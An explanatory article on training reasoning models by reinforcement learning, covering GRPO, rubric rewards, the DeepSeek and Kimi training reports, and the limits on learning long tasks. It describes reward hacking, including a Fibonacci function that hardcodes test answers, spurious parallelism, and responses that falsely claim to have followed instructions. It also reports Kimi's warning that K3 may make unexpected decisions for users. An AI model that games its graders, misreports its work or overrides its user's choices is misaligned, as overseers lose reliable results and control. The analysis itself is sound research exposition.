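# Training reasoning models by reinforcement learning with verifiable and rubric rewards, and how they behave on long tasks

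## How reinforcement learning turns a language model into a reasoning model

A reasoning model is a language model that writes a long stretch of working, called a reasoning trace, before it answers a question or takes an action. AI laboratories make such models mainly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and an update to the model makes the text of high-scoring attempts more probable. OpenAI introduced the first widely known reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek followed in January 2025 with DeepSeek-R1 and described its training in some detail. The method has since spread from mathematics and programming to open-ended questions and to agents, which are models that use tools to work through a task.

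### Pretraining and the training loop

Pretraining adjusts a neural network's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, to better predict each next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. The resulting model continues almost any text plausibly, but the continuation may not be true or useful.

The base model of a reinforcement learning run is the model the run starts from. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had been trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of mostly Chinese and English text. Once the run begins, the model is usually called the policy, because the theory treats it as a rule that assigns a probability to every possible next token or action. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, sampled from the policy token by token. The environment consists of the task, the tools, the surroundings in which the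 tools act, and the grader. An agent's rollout consists of many turns, each made up of an action and the environment's response.

Lambert's textbook chapter *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling* describes the procedure as a cycle of sampling several answers to each of several questions, updating the weights to favor the correct answers, and repeating the process, revisiting the same questions. In DeepSeek's first experiment, R1-Zero, each training step used 32 questions with 16 rollouts each, and the run lasted 10,400 steps, for a total of about 5.3 million rollouts. The only instructions in the prompt were to put the reasoning inside one pair of tags and the answer inside another. The run included no worked solutions for the model to imitate.

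The step from a score to a change in the weights rests on the policy gradient. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models*, give it in this form:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,\big(R_t-b(s_t)\big)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the weights, a_t for the token at position t, s_t for everything before it, and R_t for the reward that came afterwards. The baseline b is the expected reward, and the difference R_t − b is the advantage. The update makes the token more probable in that context if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. Subtracting a baseline removes much of the noise from the update without changing its average direction.

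The formula uses only text that the policy itself produced. The update shifts probability among attempts the policy already makes, so a task on which all attempts fail equally provides no learning signal. Many small shifts can add up, though, and it takes experiments to find out how far they move a model beyond its base.

### Preference models, verifiers and judges

The training method does not specify where the reward comes from. When the task is to explain opportunity cost in economics, one of Lambert's examples, no program can look up whether the explanation is clear and complete. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer people prefer. That prediction serves as the reward. A language model can also make the comparisons. To train R1 to be helpful, Guo and colleagues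 had an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, compare the answers, and they trained the reward model on 66,000 pairs with a clear verdict.

The sum of all prime numbers below 20 is easier to grade, because a few lines of code can extract the final number from a response and compare it with the correct answer, 77. A program that checks a result by rule is called a verifier. For programming tasks, the verifier usually runs unit tests, which feed known inputs to the model's code and compare the outputs with known results. A reward from a verifier is a verifiable reward, and training on it is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Lambert, whose team coined the term, recalls that they first planned to call these "ground truth" rewards, but dropped the phrase because many coding problems have no single reference solution, only a way to check a given solution. Guo and colleagues left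 mathematical proofs out of their training tasks because it is hard to determine whether a proof is correct.

Some questions fall between these, such as whether someone on warfarin, a blood thinner, can take ibuprofen for a headache. Good answers differ in wording, but a physician could list what they should contain. A rubric is such a list, with a weight for each criterion. A language model acting as a judge decides which criteria an answer meets, and the rubric reward combines those decisions into one number. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used language models to write a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each question in medicine and science, working from reference answers. The criteria fell into four classes: essential, important, optional and pitfall. In one version, the judge assessed each criterion separately and a fixed formula combined the decisions. In another,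 the judge saw the whole list and gave a single rating from 1 to 10.

Gunjal and colleagues point out that a verifiable reward is formally a rubric with one criterion of weight 1. But the most important difference for reliability is that a verifier applies the same rule every time, whereas a judge must interpret both the criterion and the answer, and may get either wrong. Training runs mix reward sources, and Lambert, in *The Rise of Reasoning Models*, calls the clean division between them useful for teaching but rare in practice.

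### Group relative policy optimization

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the update rule used in much of the research on reasoning models. Its predecessor, proximal policy optimization (PPO), gets its baseline from a value model, a second network that predicts the eventual reward from an unfinished rollout. The value model is about the same size as the policy, so it takes a lot of memory. Guo and colleagues think it also works poorly for long reasoning, because the policy may later revise or contradict what it wrote at the start.

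GRPO does without the value model. For each question q it samples a group of G rollouts o_1, …, o_G from the current policy, π_old, and uses the group itself as the yardstick. The new policy π_θ then maximizes

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big)\right]$$

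$$\rho_i=\frac{\pi_\theta(o_i\mid q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(o_i\mid q)},\qquad A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The advantage A_i is the difference between the reward r_i and the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 2 of 8 rollouts are correct and earn 1, while the other 6 earn 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct rollout has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. The advantages sum to zero, so the two correct rollouts together have as much weight as the six wrong ones.

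The division gives the rarer outcome more weight. A single success in eight attempts gets an advantage of +2.65, and a single failure in eight gets −2.65. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero. Lambert notes that many teams therefore select tasks the model solves roughly 20 to 80% of the time.

The ratio ρ_i compares the rollout's current probability with its probability when the policy produced it. It starts at 1 and drifts because trainers make several updates from one batch. Guo and colleagues split each batch of 8,192 rollouts over 16 updates. Clipping limits the drift. With ε = 0.2 and an advantage of +1.73, the objective grows until the ratio reaches 1.2 and then stays flat, so raising the probability further gains nothing. For a wrong rollout, the objective becomes flat once the ratio falls to 0.8. Because the formula takes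 a minimum, clipping does not apply when an update has moved a rollout's probability the wrong way, and the objective still favors moving it back. The value of ε varies widely between runs. In the first stage of R1, Guo and colleagues used ε = 10, which sets the upper limit at 11 and leaves the lower limit without effect, since a ratio of probabilities cannot be negative. They found that a low ε cut off the learning signal for many tokens, and they warn that a high one can make training unstable.

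The last term is a penalty for moving away from a reference policy π_ref, usually an earlier copy of the model. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which GRPO estimates as x − log x − 1, where x is the probability of the text under the reference policy divided by its probability under the current policy. The estimate is zero when the two probabilities are equal and about 0.19 when the text is twice as probable under the current policy. The coefficient β sets the penalty's weight. It was 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and 0.001 for R1-Zero, where the researchers also updated the reference policy every 400 steps. According to Lambert, teams now usually omit the penalty when training on single-turn mathematics, but some have brought it back for agents on long tasks.

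*DeepSeekMath* applies the ratio and the clipping to each token separately, then averages the result over the length of the rollout. With an outcome reward, which is a single grade for the final result, every token in the rollout still has the same advantage, so a correct answer reinforces useful steps and detours alike. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a process reward, which grades steps along the way, so that a token's advantage depends on the grades of the steps that end after it. Working out which steps earned or lost the reward is called credit assignment, and it gets harder as tasks get longer.

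### Computing a rubric reward

A rubric reward enters GRPO as the number r_i like any other. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compute it as follows, where w_k is the weight of criterion k and g_k is 1 if the judge finds that the criterion holds and 0 if not:

$$R=\frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\,g_k+\sum_{w_k<0}|w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

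A criterion with a negative weight describes a fault, and an answer that avoids the fault earns the weight's absolute value. For the question about warfarin and ibuprofen, a small rubric might give 5 for a warning that the combination raises the risk of bleeding, 3 for advice to ask a doctor or pharmacist about another painkiller, and −2 for telling the reader to skip the warfarin. An answer that gives only the warning earns 5 for the warning, 0 for the missing advice and 2 for avoiding the fault, so its reward is 7 / 10 = 0.7.

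*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a different formula as the standard choice. It adds up the weights of all criteria that hold, divides by the sum of the positive weights, and clips the result to between 0 and 1, so the same answer scores 5 / 8 = 0.625. The difference mostly doesn't matter for GRPO. Before clipping, the two formulas differ on a given question only by a constant and a scale factor, and GRPO removes both when it subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation. Clipping at zero is the exception, because an answer containing only the dangerous advice has a total of −2, which becomes 0, the same score as a blank answer. Under the formula of Mahmoud and colleagues, the blank answer gets 0.2 and the dangerous one gets 0, so the policy still has a reason to avoid the dangerous advice.

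The wording of a criterion also affects the score. If the rubric's writer rephrases the fault as a merit ("does not tell the reader to skip the blood thinner", weight +2), the same answer scores 0.7 instead of 0.625 under the clipped formula. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of professional questions in fields such as law and finance, adjusts each score by the lowest score possible on its rubric, partly to reduce this effect. Gunjal and colleagues phrased their pitfalls positively from the start.

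### Reward hacking

Reward hacking is raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. In one of Lambert's sample tasks, the model must write a function that returns the nth Fibonacci number, and three unit tests check that it returns 0 for n = 0, 1 for n = 1 and 55 for n = 10. A program that stores these three results and returns 0 for every other input passes all the tests and receives the full reward, even though the correct answer for n = 9 is 34. GRPO does not distinguish this program from a real solution, so if the policy samples it, the update makes it more probable.

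More tests make the shortcut harder, and Guo and colleagues chose test cases for their contest problems that exposed submissions known to be wrong. A rubric can be exploited in a different way, because meeting some criteria can make up for missing others. An answer to the ibuprofen question that leaves out the bleeding warning still gets 0.5 if it sends the reader to a pharmacist and avoids the fault.

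Learned graders are the most vulnerable to over-optimization. When Guo and colleagues trained against their helpfulness reward model, the reward kept rising while the model's results on Codeforces, a programming contest site, got worse. They used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final stage, and avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks. Lambert considers models robust to this kind of over-optimization in mathematics and code, but the Fibonacci example suggests that this is true only to the extent that the tests are reliable.

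### Pass@k

Researchers often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts at a problem succeeds, averaged over the problems in a test. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its pass@k on that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose model A has a 5% chance of solving each problem in a test on any attempt, while model B always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest. With one attempt per problem, A scores 5% on average and B scores 60%. B stays at 60% for any number of attempts k, because it solves the same problems each time. A's average rises to 58% with 17 attempts, passes B's score at 18, and reaches 1 − 0.95^64, or about 96%, at 64. A training method that turned A into B would raise pass@1 twelvefold and lower pass@64 by more than a third.

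In practice the probability p is unknown, and researchers estimate pass@k from n attempts of which c were correct:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{pass@}k}=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

With 2 correct attempts out of 8, the estimate for pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or about 79%. Pass@k measures whether the model can produce a correct solution in k attempts, but to benefit from this, a user needs a way to identify the correct attempt. One way is majority voting, which selects the most frequent answer. Its score is a different metric from pass@k.

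### o1 and DeepSeek-R1

Researchers tried rewarding language models for correct answers before 2024. Lambert lists several attempts, including STaR (the "self-taught reasoner") and TRICE from 2022 and 2023, and suggests that the approach became workable only from about 2024, when base models were good enough.

*Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI's September 12 announcement of o1, showed what reinforcement learning could do at scale. It reported results on the AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students. On the 2024 exams, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt each, and 83% by majority vote over 64 attempts. OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% according to the text and 9.3% according to the appendix. Accuracy rose steadily both with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think when answering. OpenAI disclosed very little about the method.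 It said that a large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm trains the chain of thought, but did not describe the tasks or the graders. It also withheld the raw reasoning traces from users, citing competitive advantage among its reasons.

DeepSeek showed the mechanism four months later with R1-Zero. Its reward depended only on whether the answer was correct and the output followed the required format. Over the training run, pass@1 on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and majority voting raised accuracy to 86.7%. The rollouts also grew longer, and self-correction became more common. R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek added example solutions and further training stages for R1, which reached 79.8% pass@1.

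The size of the gain depends on which model R1-Zero is compared with. Liu and colleagues report 71.0% for R1-Zero and 39.2% for DeepSeek-V3, a finished chat model from the same base. That difference of 31.8 points is about half the 62.3-point rise from the base model. Leaked test questions are a smaller concern. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their filter for test questions in the training text would miss paraphrases, but R1-Zero also scored 88.1% on a 2024 Chinese olympiad held after the base model's data ended.

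The base model had already been trained on a good deal of mathematics and code, including worked reasoning, and on some web pages that contained answers written by OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues' explanation is that the base model could already produce plausible candidate solutions, and that reinforcement learning identified the good ones and made them more likely.

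## What the laboratories have disclosed about how they train

Several developers have followed DeepSeek in publishing technical reports alongside their models' weights. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, have both described their reinforcement learning at some length. Each report records what one team did to one model and how well the model then performed. This can show that a training method works at full scale, but seldom shows which parts of it mattered.

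### Separate specialists

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) presents two models that can take in up to a million tokens of text at once (their context). The larger, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion weights and uses 49 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek first trained specialists in domains such as mathematics, coding, agent tasks and instruction following. Each specialist started from the base model and was trained to imitate good examples from its domain (supervised fine-tuning), then trained by GRPO with its own prompts and rewards. A single model then learned from all the specialists. This last step replaced the stage of reinforcement learning on several kinds of task at once that DeepSeek had used for its previous model, V3.2.

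Moonshot's K3, from July 2026, follows a similar plan. The abstract of its technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), mentions reinforcement learning in three domains (general, agentic and coding) and at several levels of reasoning effort. According to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, an outside analysis of the report, Moonshot trained nine specialists, one for each domain at each of three effort levels. *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, describes merging five specialists.

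Three developers have used the same plan, which shows that it is practical. This is weaker evidence that training specialists works better than a single mixed run, because the companies study each other's work. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, another outside analysis, traces several parts of K3's architecture to DeepSeek, and the training plan may have spread the same way.

### Levels of reasoning effort

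V4 answers without a reasoning trace in Non-think mode, reasons first in High mode, and reasons for longer in Max mode. DeepSeek trained different specialists for the modes, with different context limits and different penalties on the reward for long outputs. The penalty was milder for Max mode, which also adds an instruction to the prompt to reason exhaustively.

The benefit varies a lot between tasks. On the February 2026 problems of HMMT, a high-school mathematics tournament, V4-Pro scores 31.7% in Non-think mode, 94.0% in High and 95.2% in Max. On Apex, a harder set of mathematics problems, it scores 0.4%, 27.4% and 38.3%. On SWE-bench Verified, where a model repairs real software, the scores range only from 73.6% to 80.6%. In the mathematics tests, DeepSeek also allowed the modes different amounts of context, from 8,000 to 384,000 tokens, so the figures do not isolate the effect of the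 length penalty.

For K3, Moonshot set a token budget for each problem and gave a reward of −1 to any rollout that exceeded it. Moonshot began training with the largest budget, then gradually reduced the budget to produce the lower-effort models.

Moonshot found that models trained under rigid length budgets kept cutting their reasoning short even when they later had more room. *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) proposes a remedy called Toggle, which alternates between two reward rules. In one phase, if the model already solves a problem often enough, a correct answer earns its reward only if it fits the budget. In the other phase, length does not affect the reward. The budget is a chosen percentile of the lengths of the model's own correct answers, measured once at the start.

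Suppose the threshold is a 50% success rate and 6 of 8 rollouts are correct. A correct rollout that exceeds the budget gets a reward of 0 in the limited phase and 1 in the free phase. If only 3 of the 8 are correct, a correct rollout over the budget gets 1 in both phases, so the model can still explore long solutions to problems that are hard for it. Moonshot tested Toggle on an earlier model, K2 Thinking. Toggle reduced output by 25 to 30% on average with a negligible effect on performance, and the reasoning contained far fewer repeated checks. After training on mathematics and programming alone, the model also wrote less on general science and knowledge questions, but answered them slightly less accurately.

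### The policy as its own judge

DeepSeek used verifiers and test cases where it could. For tasks that are hard to verify, it stopped using the kind of separate reward model it had trained for R1. Instead, it assembled tasks with rubrics and graded the rollouts with a generative reward model, a language model that can reason in writing before it gives a verdict. In V4, the policy itself is this judge, and reinforcement learning trains it both to attempt tasks and to grade the attempts. DeepSeek describes the resulting scores as highly robust and says it needed only a small, varied set of human annotations. It gives no measurements to support either claim and does not explain how it rewarded good judging.

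*Kimi K2* (2025) had already described a related scheme in more detail. K2 writes several responses to an open-ended prompt, then acts as a critic and compares them in pairs against a set of rubrics. Some rubrics express general values for the assistant, some are meant to block reward hacking, and Moonshot's data team wrote others for particular kinds of instruction. The reward comes from the resulting ranking. Apart from some mandatory criteria, the critic decides how much each rubric counts instead of applying fixed weights.

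Moonshot first trained the critic on examples of human and other preferences during supervised fine-tuning. It then continued to update the critic throughout reinforcement learning, using rollouts from tasks with verifiable rewards. These updates are meant to raise the critic's standards as the policy improves. A fixed critic would not keep up with the policy, and the policy would have time to learn the critic's weaknesses.

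When a model grades its own outputs, it may miss the same errors it missed while writing, and the reward then reinforces them. Updates on verifiable tasks correct this only to the extent that skill at judging mathematics and code carries over to judging a story or a piece of advice. Moonshot asserts that it does, but gives no measurements.

With K2.5, Moonshot extended such judges to coding and search agents, scoring their work for qualities such as relevance, level of detail and visual appearance, in addition to the verified reward for getting the task right. Moonshot used several alternative rubrics for different kinds of task so that the policy could not adapt to just one.

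### On-policy distillation

Distillation trains a student model to reproduce the behavior of a teacher. In its classic form, the student imitates text that the teacher wrote, so it gets no practice in the situations its own mistakes lead to. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text, and the teacher's probabilities show what the teacher would have written next at each point. For V4, more than ten specialists served as teachers, and DeepSeek gives the loss as

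$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{OPD}}(\theta)=\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{E_i}\big)$$

where π_θ is the student, π_{E_i} is specialist i and w_i is that specialist's weight. At each position, the KL divergence adds up, over every token v in the vocabulary, the student's probability of v times the logarithm of the ratio between the student's and the teacher's probabilities:

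$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\sum_v \pi_\theta(v)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(v)}{\pi_{E_i}(v)}$$

If a vocabulary has two tokens, and the student gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 while the teacher gives them 0.4 and 0.6, the student's KL divergence from the teacher is 0.8 × ln 2 + 0.2 × ln ⅓, or about 0.33. The divergence falls to zero as the student's probabilities approach the teacher's.

A method that needs less computation considers only the token the student wrote. That token's advantage is the logarithm of the teacher's probability divided by the student's, which fits directly into existing reinforcement learning software. In the example, the advantage is −0.69 when the student writes the first token and +1.10 when it writes the second. The average, weighted by the student's probabilities, is −0.33, so the estimate is correct on average, but individual values vary widely. DeepSeek found that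 this noise often made training unstable and computed the full sum instead. That required extra engineering because the vocabulary has more than 100,000 tokens. DeepSeek stored each teacher's last internal state and recalculated the probabilities when needed. Moonshot kept the single-token version for K3 and clipped the log-ratio to limit extreme values.

As written, DeepSeek's loss trains the student to match every teacher at once, but the accompanying text describes the student following the mathematics specialist on mathematics and the coding specialist on code. DeepSeek also sorts its training samples by teacher, which suggests that each sample has only one. In K3, the teacher is the specialist that matches the rollout's domain and effort level.

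Distillation makes credit assignment much easier. An outcome reward gives a 10,000-token rollout a single grade, while a teacher provides a target at all 10,000 positions. But the specialists that serve as teachers must first learn the task from ordinary rewards, so credit assignment is still hard at that stage. Distillation can also pass on reward hacking. The distillation loss contains no grader, but if a specialist has learned to exploit its own grader, the student lowers its loss by copying the exploit too.

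DeepSeek says that distillation practically avoids the loss of performance that often follows mixed reinforcement learning or the direct averaging of specialists' weights, but it does not report a run that compares these methods. V4 does better than V3.2 on benchmarks, but the two models also differ in architecture and pretraining, so the improvement is not clear evidence for the claim.

### Tasks and tools

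Training agents by reinforcement learning requires many tasks, but connecting them to real services is costly and raises privacy problems. For K2, Moonshot collected more than 3,000 real tools from public code repositories and used language models to invent over 20,000 more, in areas such as financial trading and robot control. It then created thousands of agents, each with its own instructions and selection of tools, and wrote tasks for them. Each task had a rubric listing the success criteria, expected tool use and checkpoints.

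Moonshot used language models to play the users and a simulator to play the tools. The simulator tracked the effects of earlier actions and occasionally introduced failures. A judge compared each finished attempt with the rubric, and Moonshot kept only the successful ones for supervised fine-tuning. Moonshot therefore used the rubrics at this stage to select training examples, not to give rewards. It acknowledges that simulated tools are not fully realistic, and it ran real code for programming tasks.

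Moonshot's reinforcement learning for K2 included tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics, logic puzzles and programming contests. The company turned problem reports and proposed code changes from GitHub into software tasks with unit tests. It ran the code in sandboxes, isolated environments where an agent's commands cannot affect other systems. Moonshot could run more than 10,000 sandboxes at once. For instruction following, a program checked requirements such as length, and a judge assessed those that needed interpretation. The company also checked for responses that falsely claimed to have followed an instruction.

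*How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* describes more extensive precautions of this kind in K3's environments. When the task is to optimize code for graphics processors, the reward depends on correctness and on speed relative to expert code. The grader penalizes shortcuts such as storing earlier inputs or calculating with lower precision. A web project that fails to build, or that fakes the requested product, earns no reward. Moonshot also varied the harness (the software that supplies a model with its tools, instructions and memory) between groups of tasks. A model trained in only one harness might learn habits that work only there.

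### Parallel agents

Some tasks, such as searching many independent sources, take too long for one agent working step by step. For K2.5, Moonshot trained an orchestrator, a model that can divide a task among subagents and run them at the same time. Training updated only the orchestrator. The subagents were earlier versions of the policy with frozen weights, and the orchestrator received their results as it would a tool's output.

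Freezing them simplifies credit assignment. If the final answer is wrong, the fault may lie with the division of the task or with any of the subagents, and an outcome reward does not distinguish between these. With frozen subagents, every update concerns the orchestrator's decisions. Its reward has three terms:

$$r_{\mathrm{PARL}}=\lambda_1 r_{\mathrm{parallel}}+\lambda_2 r_{\mathrm{finish}}+r_{\mathrm{perf}}$$

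The last term, r_perf, grades the result. The first is a bonus for starting subagents, which Moonshot added because the orchestrator otherwise tended to do all the work itself. But this bonus can lead to a form of reward hacking that Moonshot calls spurious parallelism, in which the orchestrator starts many subagents without dividing the task usefully. The middle term counters this by rewarding completed subtasks, though an orchestrator could presumably still collect both bonuses by assigning trivial ones. Moonshot reduced λ_1 and λ_2 to zero during training, so that only the result counted by the end.

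Moonshot also limited the length of the work, measured in what it calls critical steps. For each stage, it adds the orchestrator's own steps to those of the slowest subagent. If the orchestrator takes 1 step to start three subagents that need 10, 12 and 30 steps, the stage counts as 31 critical steps, although the total work is 53 steps. Splitting the longest job evenly between two subagents lowers the count to 16, but adding subagents with nothing useful to do does not lower it. Moonshot reports that accuracy and the degree of parallelism rose together during training, but this does not show how much each part of the reward contributed.

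### Keeping long rollouts intact

Long rollouts create problems that rarely arise with a single answer to a mathematics question. One is that the update may apply to tokens the policy never sampled. This can happen when the software converts a conversation to text after each turn and then tokenizes it again, because the same text can often be tokenized in more than one way. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes a system that avoids this by passing the exact tokens and their probabilities from the rollout to the training software. In this system, a verifier or judge scores the whole rollout at the end.

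Models also need to keep their reasoning from one turn to the next. V3.2 kept its reasoning traces while it used tools but discarded them whenever the user sent a new message, so it had to work out again where the task stood. V4 keeps its entire reasoning history in tasks with tools but still discards old reasoning in ordinary conversation. Kimi also trained K3 with its full history. In its launch announcement, Kimi (2026) warns that K3's output quality may become highly unstable if a harness fails to return the earlier reasoning, or if a user switches to K3 partway through another model's session.

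On a large computing cluster, hardware failures and urgent jobs interrupt some rollouts. DeepSeek warns that restarting these from scratch makes the policy more prone to short outputs. Short rollouts are more likely to finish before an interruption, so they are overrepresented in the sample the policy trains on. Suppose every 1,000 tokens carry a 5% risk of interruption, and the policy produces rollouts of 2,000 and 40,000 tokens equally often. A short rollout finishes without interruption about 90% of the time, and a long one about 13%. If the system draws a new rollout after every interruption, about 88% of the completed rollouts will be short.

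To remove the bias, DeepSeek saves every token as soon as the model produces it and resumes from the saved text. Repeating the rollout with the same random numbers would also work if the software were fully deterministic, but it would waste the work already done.

Even without failures, a few very long rollouts can hold up a whole batch. Moonshot pauses them and resumes them in the next round of training. By then the weights have changed, so one rollout may contain text from several versions of the policy. The update rule has to tolerate this. K2's rule differs from GRPO and minimizes the average of

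$$\Big(r_i-\bar r-\tau\log\frac{\pi_\theta(o_i\mid q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(o_i\mid q)}\Big)^2$$

where r̄ is the group's average reward. The expression is zero when the logarithm of the probability ratio equals (r_i − r̄)/τ. A rollout that scores 0.75 above average has a target ratio of 2.1 if τ = 1 and 1.16 if τ = 5, so a larger τ keeps the new policy closer to the old one. For K2.5, Moonshot changed the rule and added a limit for individual tokens. A token whose probability has moved too far contributes nothing to the policy gradient, whichever direction the advantage points. GRPO's clipping, by contrast, still allows an update to pull a token back. Moonshot considers the stricter limit essential for stable training on long tasks with tools.

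The sandbox needs the same protection as the text. DeepSeek can run hundreds of thousands of sandboxes at once and logs every command with its result. When an interrupted rollout resumes, the system returns the logged results instead of rerunning the commands. Otherwise, a command that adds a line to a file, for example, would add it twice.

K3's sandboxes are small virtual machines that Moonshot can pause, copy and restore. According to both outside analyses of the K3 report, Moonshot used about 51.2 million sandboxes over training and evaluation. Both also report that saving a sandbox takes 133 milliseconds and restarting it takes 49. Fast saving and restarting matter because a sandbox can spend about 98% of its time waiting for the model to write, and a paused sandbox uses no processor time or memory. A grader can also run tests on a copy of a sandbox without changing the original.

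### What the reports leave out

These recipes come from laboratories whose models trail the strongest ones. DeepSeek estimates that V4's reasoning is three to six months behind the frontier, and Kimi places K3 behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI did not describe the tasks or graders it used to train o1. The open recipes show what a well-resourced laboratory can achieve with known methods, but not whether closed competitors use specialists, self-judging or distillation in the same way.

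Even the open reports omit much of what outsiders would need to look for flaws in the rewards. DeepSeek gives the distillation loss in full, but its account of post-training omits the rubrics and the formula for the length penalties. Moonshot printed some of K2's rubrics in an appendix. *INTELLECT-3* (2025) was released with the model, its training environments and the complete training framework, so anyone can run the graders in those environments and look for wrong answers that score well. Outsiders can test V4 and K3 themselves, but have to infer what the training rewarded.

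Controlled comparisons, or ablations, which change one ingredient and keep the rest, are scarce for reinforcement learning. Moonshot's K2 report includes such a comparison for pretraining. To test whether rewriting source texts helps a model learn facts, Moonshot compared ten passes over the original texts with one pass over ten rewritten versions. Accuracy on a set of factual questions was 23.8% with the originals and 28.9% with the rewritten versions. Moonshot credits the self-critique reward, used in reinforcement learning, with broad improvements but reports no such comparison for it. A likely reason is the expense of a second full-scale run, though smaller experiments would be possible.

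Developers also choose which results to publish. DeepSeek wrote 30 office tasks in Chinese, ran them in its own harness, and reports that V4-Pro tied or beat Claude Opus 4.6 on 63% of them. Independent tests provide a partial check. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, ranked K3 fourth among 580 models, which is consistent with Moonshot's description of its standing. Such tests can confirm that a model is good, but they show little about which parts of its training made it so.

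Some disclosures run against a company's interest. Kimi warns that K3 may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf when it meets a minor problem or an unclear instruction. Kimi attributes this to the training's emphasis on long, difficult tasks. The explanation is plausible, because an agent that stops to ask a question may never complete a task in an environment where no one can answer. But Kimi does not report training a version of K3 on a different mix of tasks, so the explanation remains an interpretation.

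## What mathematics says about learning a long task from a final grade

Simple probability is enough to derive some limits on reinforcement learning that apply to every training run. If we treat a task as a chain of steps and reward only a pass/fail outcome, we can calculate how quickly training gets harder as tasks get longer.

### How errors compound

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability q, and the task succeeds only if all n steps are right. The success rate p, and the number of steps at which the agent reaches a given success rate, are then

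$$p=q^{\,n},\qquad n=\frac{\ln p}{\ln q}$$

If each step succeeds with probability q = 0.99, a 100-step task succeeds 37% of the time and a 69-step task about half the time. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) points out that, because of compounding, small gains in q also greatly increase the length of task an agent can complete. Raising q to 0.995 doubles the length at which the agent succeeds half the time to 138 steps, and raising it to 0.999 increases it to 693. On a test of single steps, either change would improve accuracy by less than one percentage point.

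The formula assumes that every step is equally reliable, that mistakes are independent, and that the agent never corrects them. If the agent instead repairs a share c of its mistakes before they do lasting damage, the chance that a step ruins the task falls from 1 − q to (1 − q)(1 − c). With q = 0.99 and c = 0.9, that chance is 0.1%, and the 100-step task succeeds 90% of the time instead of 37%. An agent that made a tenth as many mistakes and repaired none would have the same success rate, but wouldn't spend time on repairs.

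Reliability can also drop partway through. If q is 0.99 for the first 50 steps and 0.98 for the next 50, the success rate is 22%. According to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, real agents' success rates fall both above and below the simple curve. In the puzzles studied in *LEAD* (2026), each step is easy and the plan is trivial or provided. Accuracy still falls rapidly as the puzzles get longer, so a model can fail a long task that has no hard steps.

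In 2023, the AI researcher Yann LeCun applied the same formula to individual tokens as a reason to doubt that language models could produce long correct answers. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) replies that tokens differ in importance, and cites a measurement in which only about 9% of the tokens in ordinary text depended strongly on distant context. If only 9 tokens in 100 could make an answer wrong, and each was 99% reliable, a 100-token answer would be correct 91% of the time. The paper also argues that majority voting could not help if errors compounded uniformly. This argument is less convincing, because a correct answer that appears in 37% of attempts still wins the vote if the wrong answers are all different.

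### Groups in which every rollout fails

At 99% reliability per step, the success rate falls to 1% at 458 steps. GRPO gets no signal from a group in which every rollout fails. If rollouts are independent, the probability of this for a group of G is

$$P(\text{all fail})=(1-p)^G$$

For p = 0.01 and G = 16, the chance that every rollout in a group fails is 0.99^16, or 85%. A group needs 69 rollouts to have an even chance of containing a success. *I-SDPO* (2026) reports the chance of an all-failure group of 16 at higher success rates: 18.5% at p = 0.1, 2.8% at 0.2 and 0.33% at 0.3. Groups in which every rollout succeeds also give no signal, but they are a problem only on easy tasks. *DRIFT* (2026) accounts for both kinds and finds that at least 83% of groups are useful when p is between 0.2 and 0.8. Its figures correspond to groups of eight, and Lambert reports that this range of p is common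 practice.

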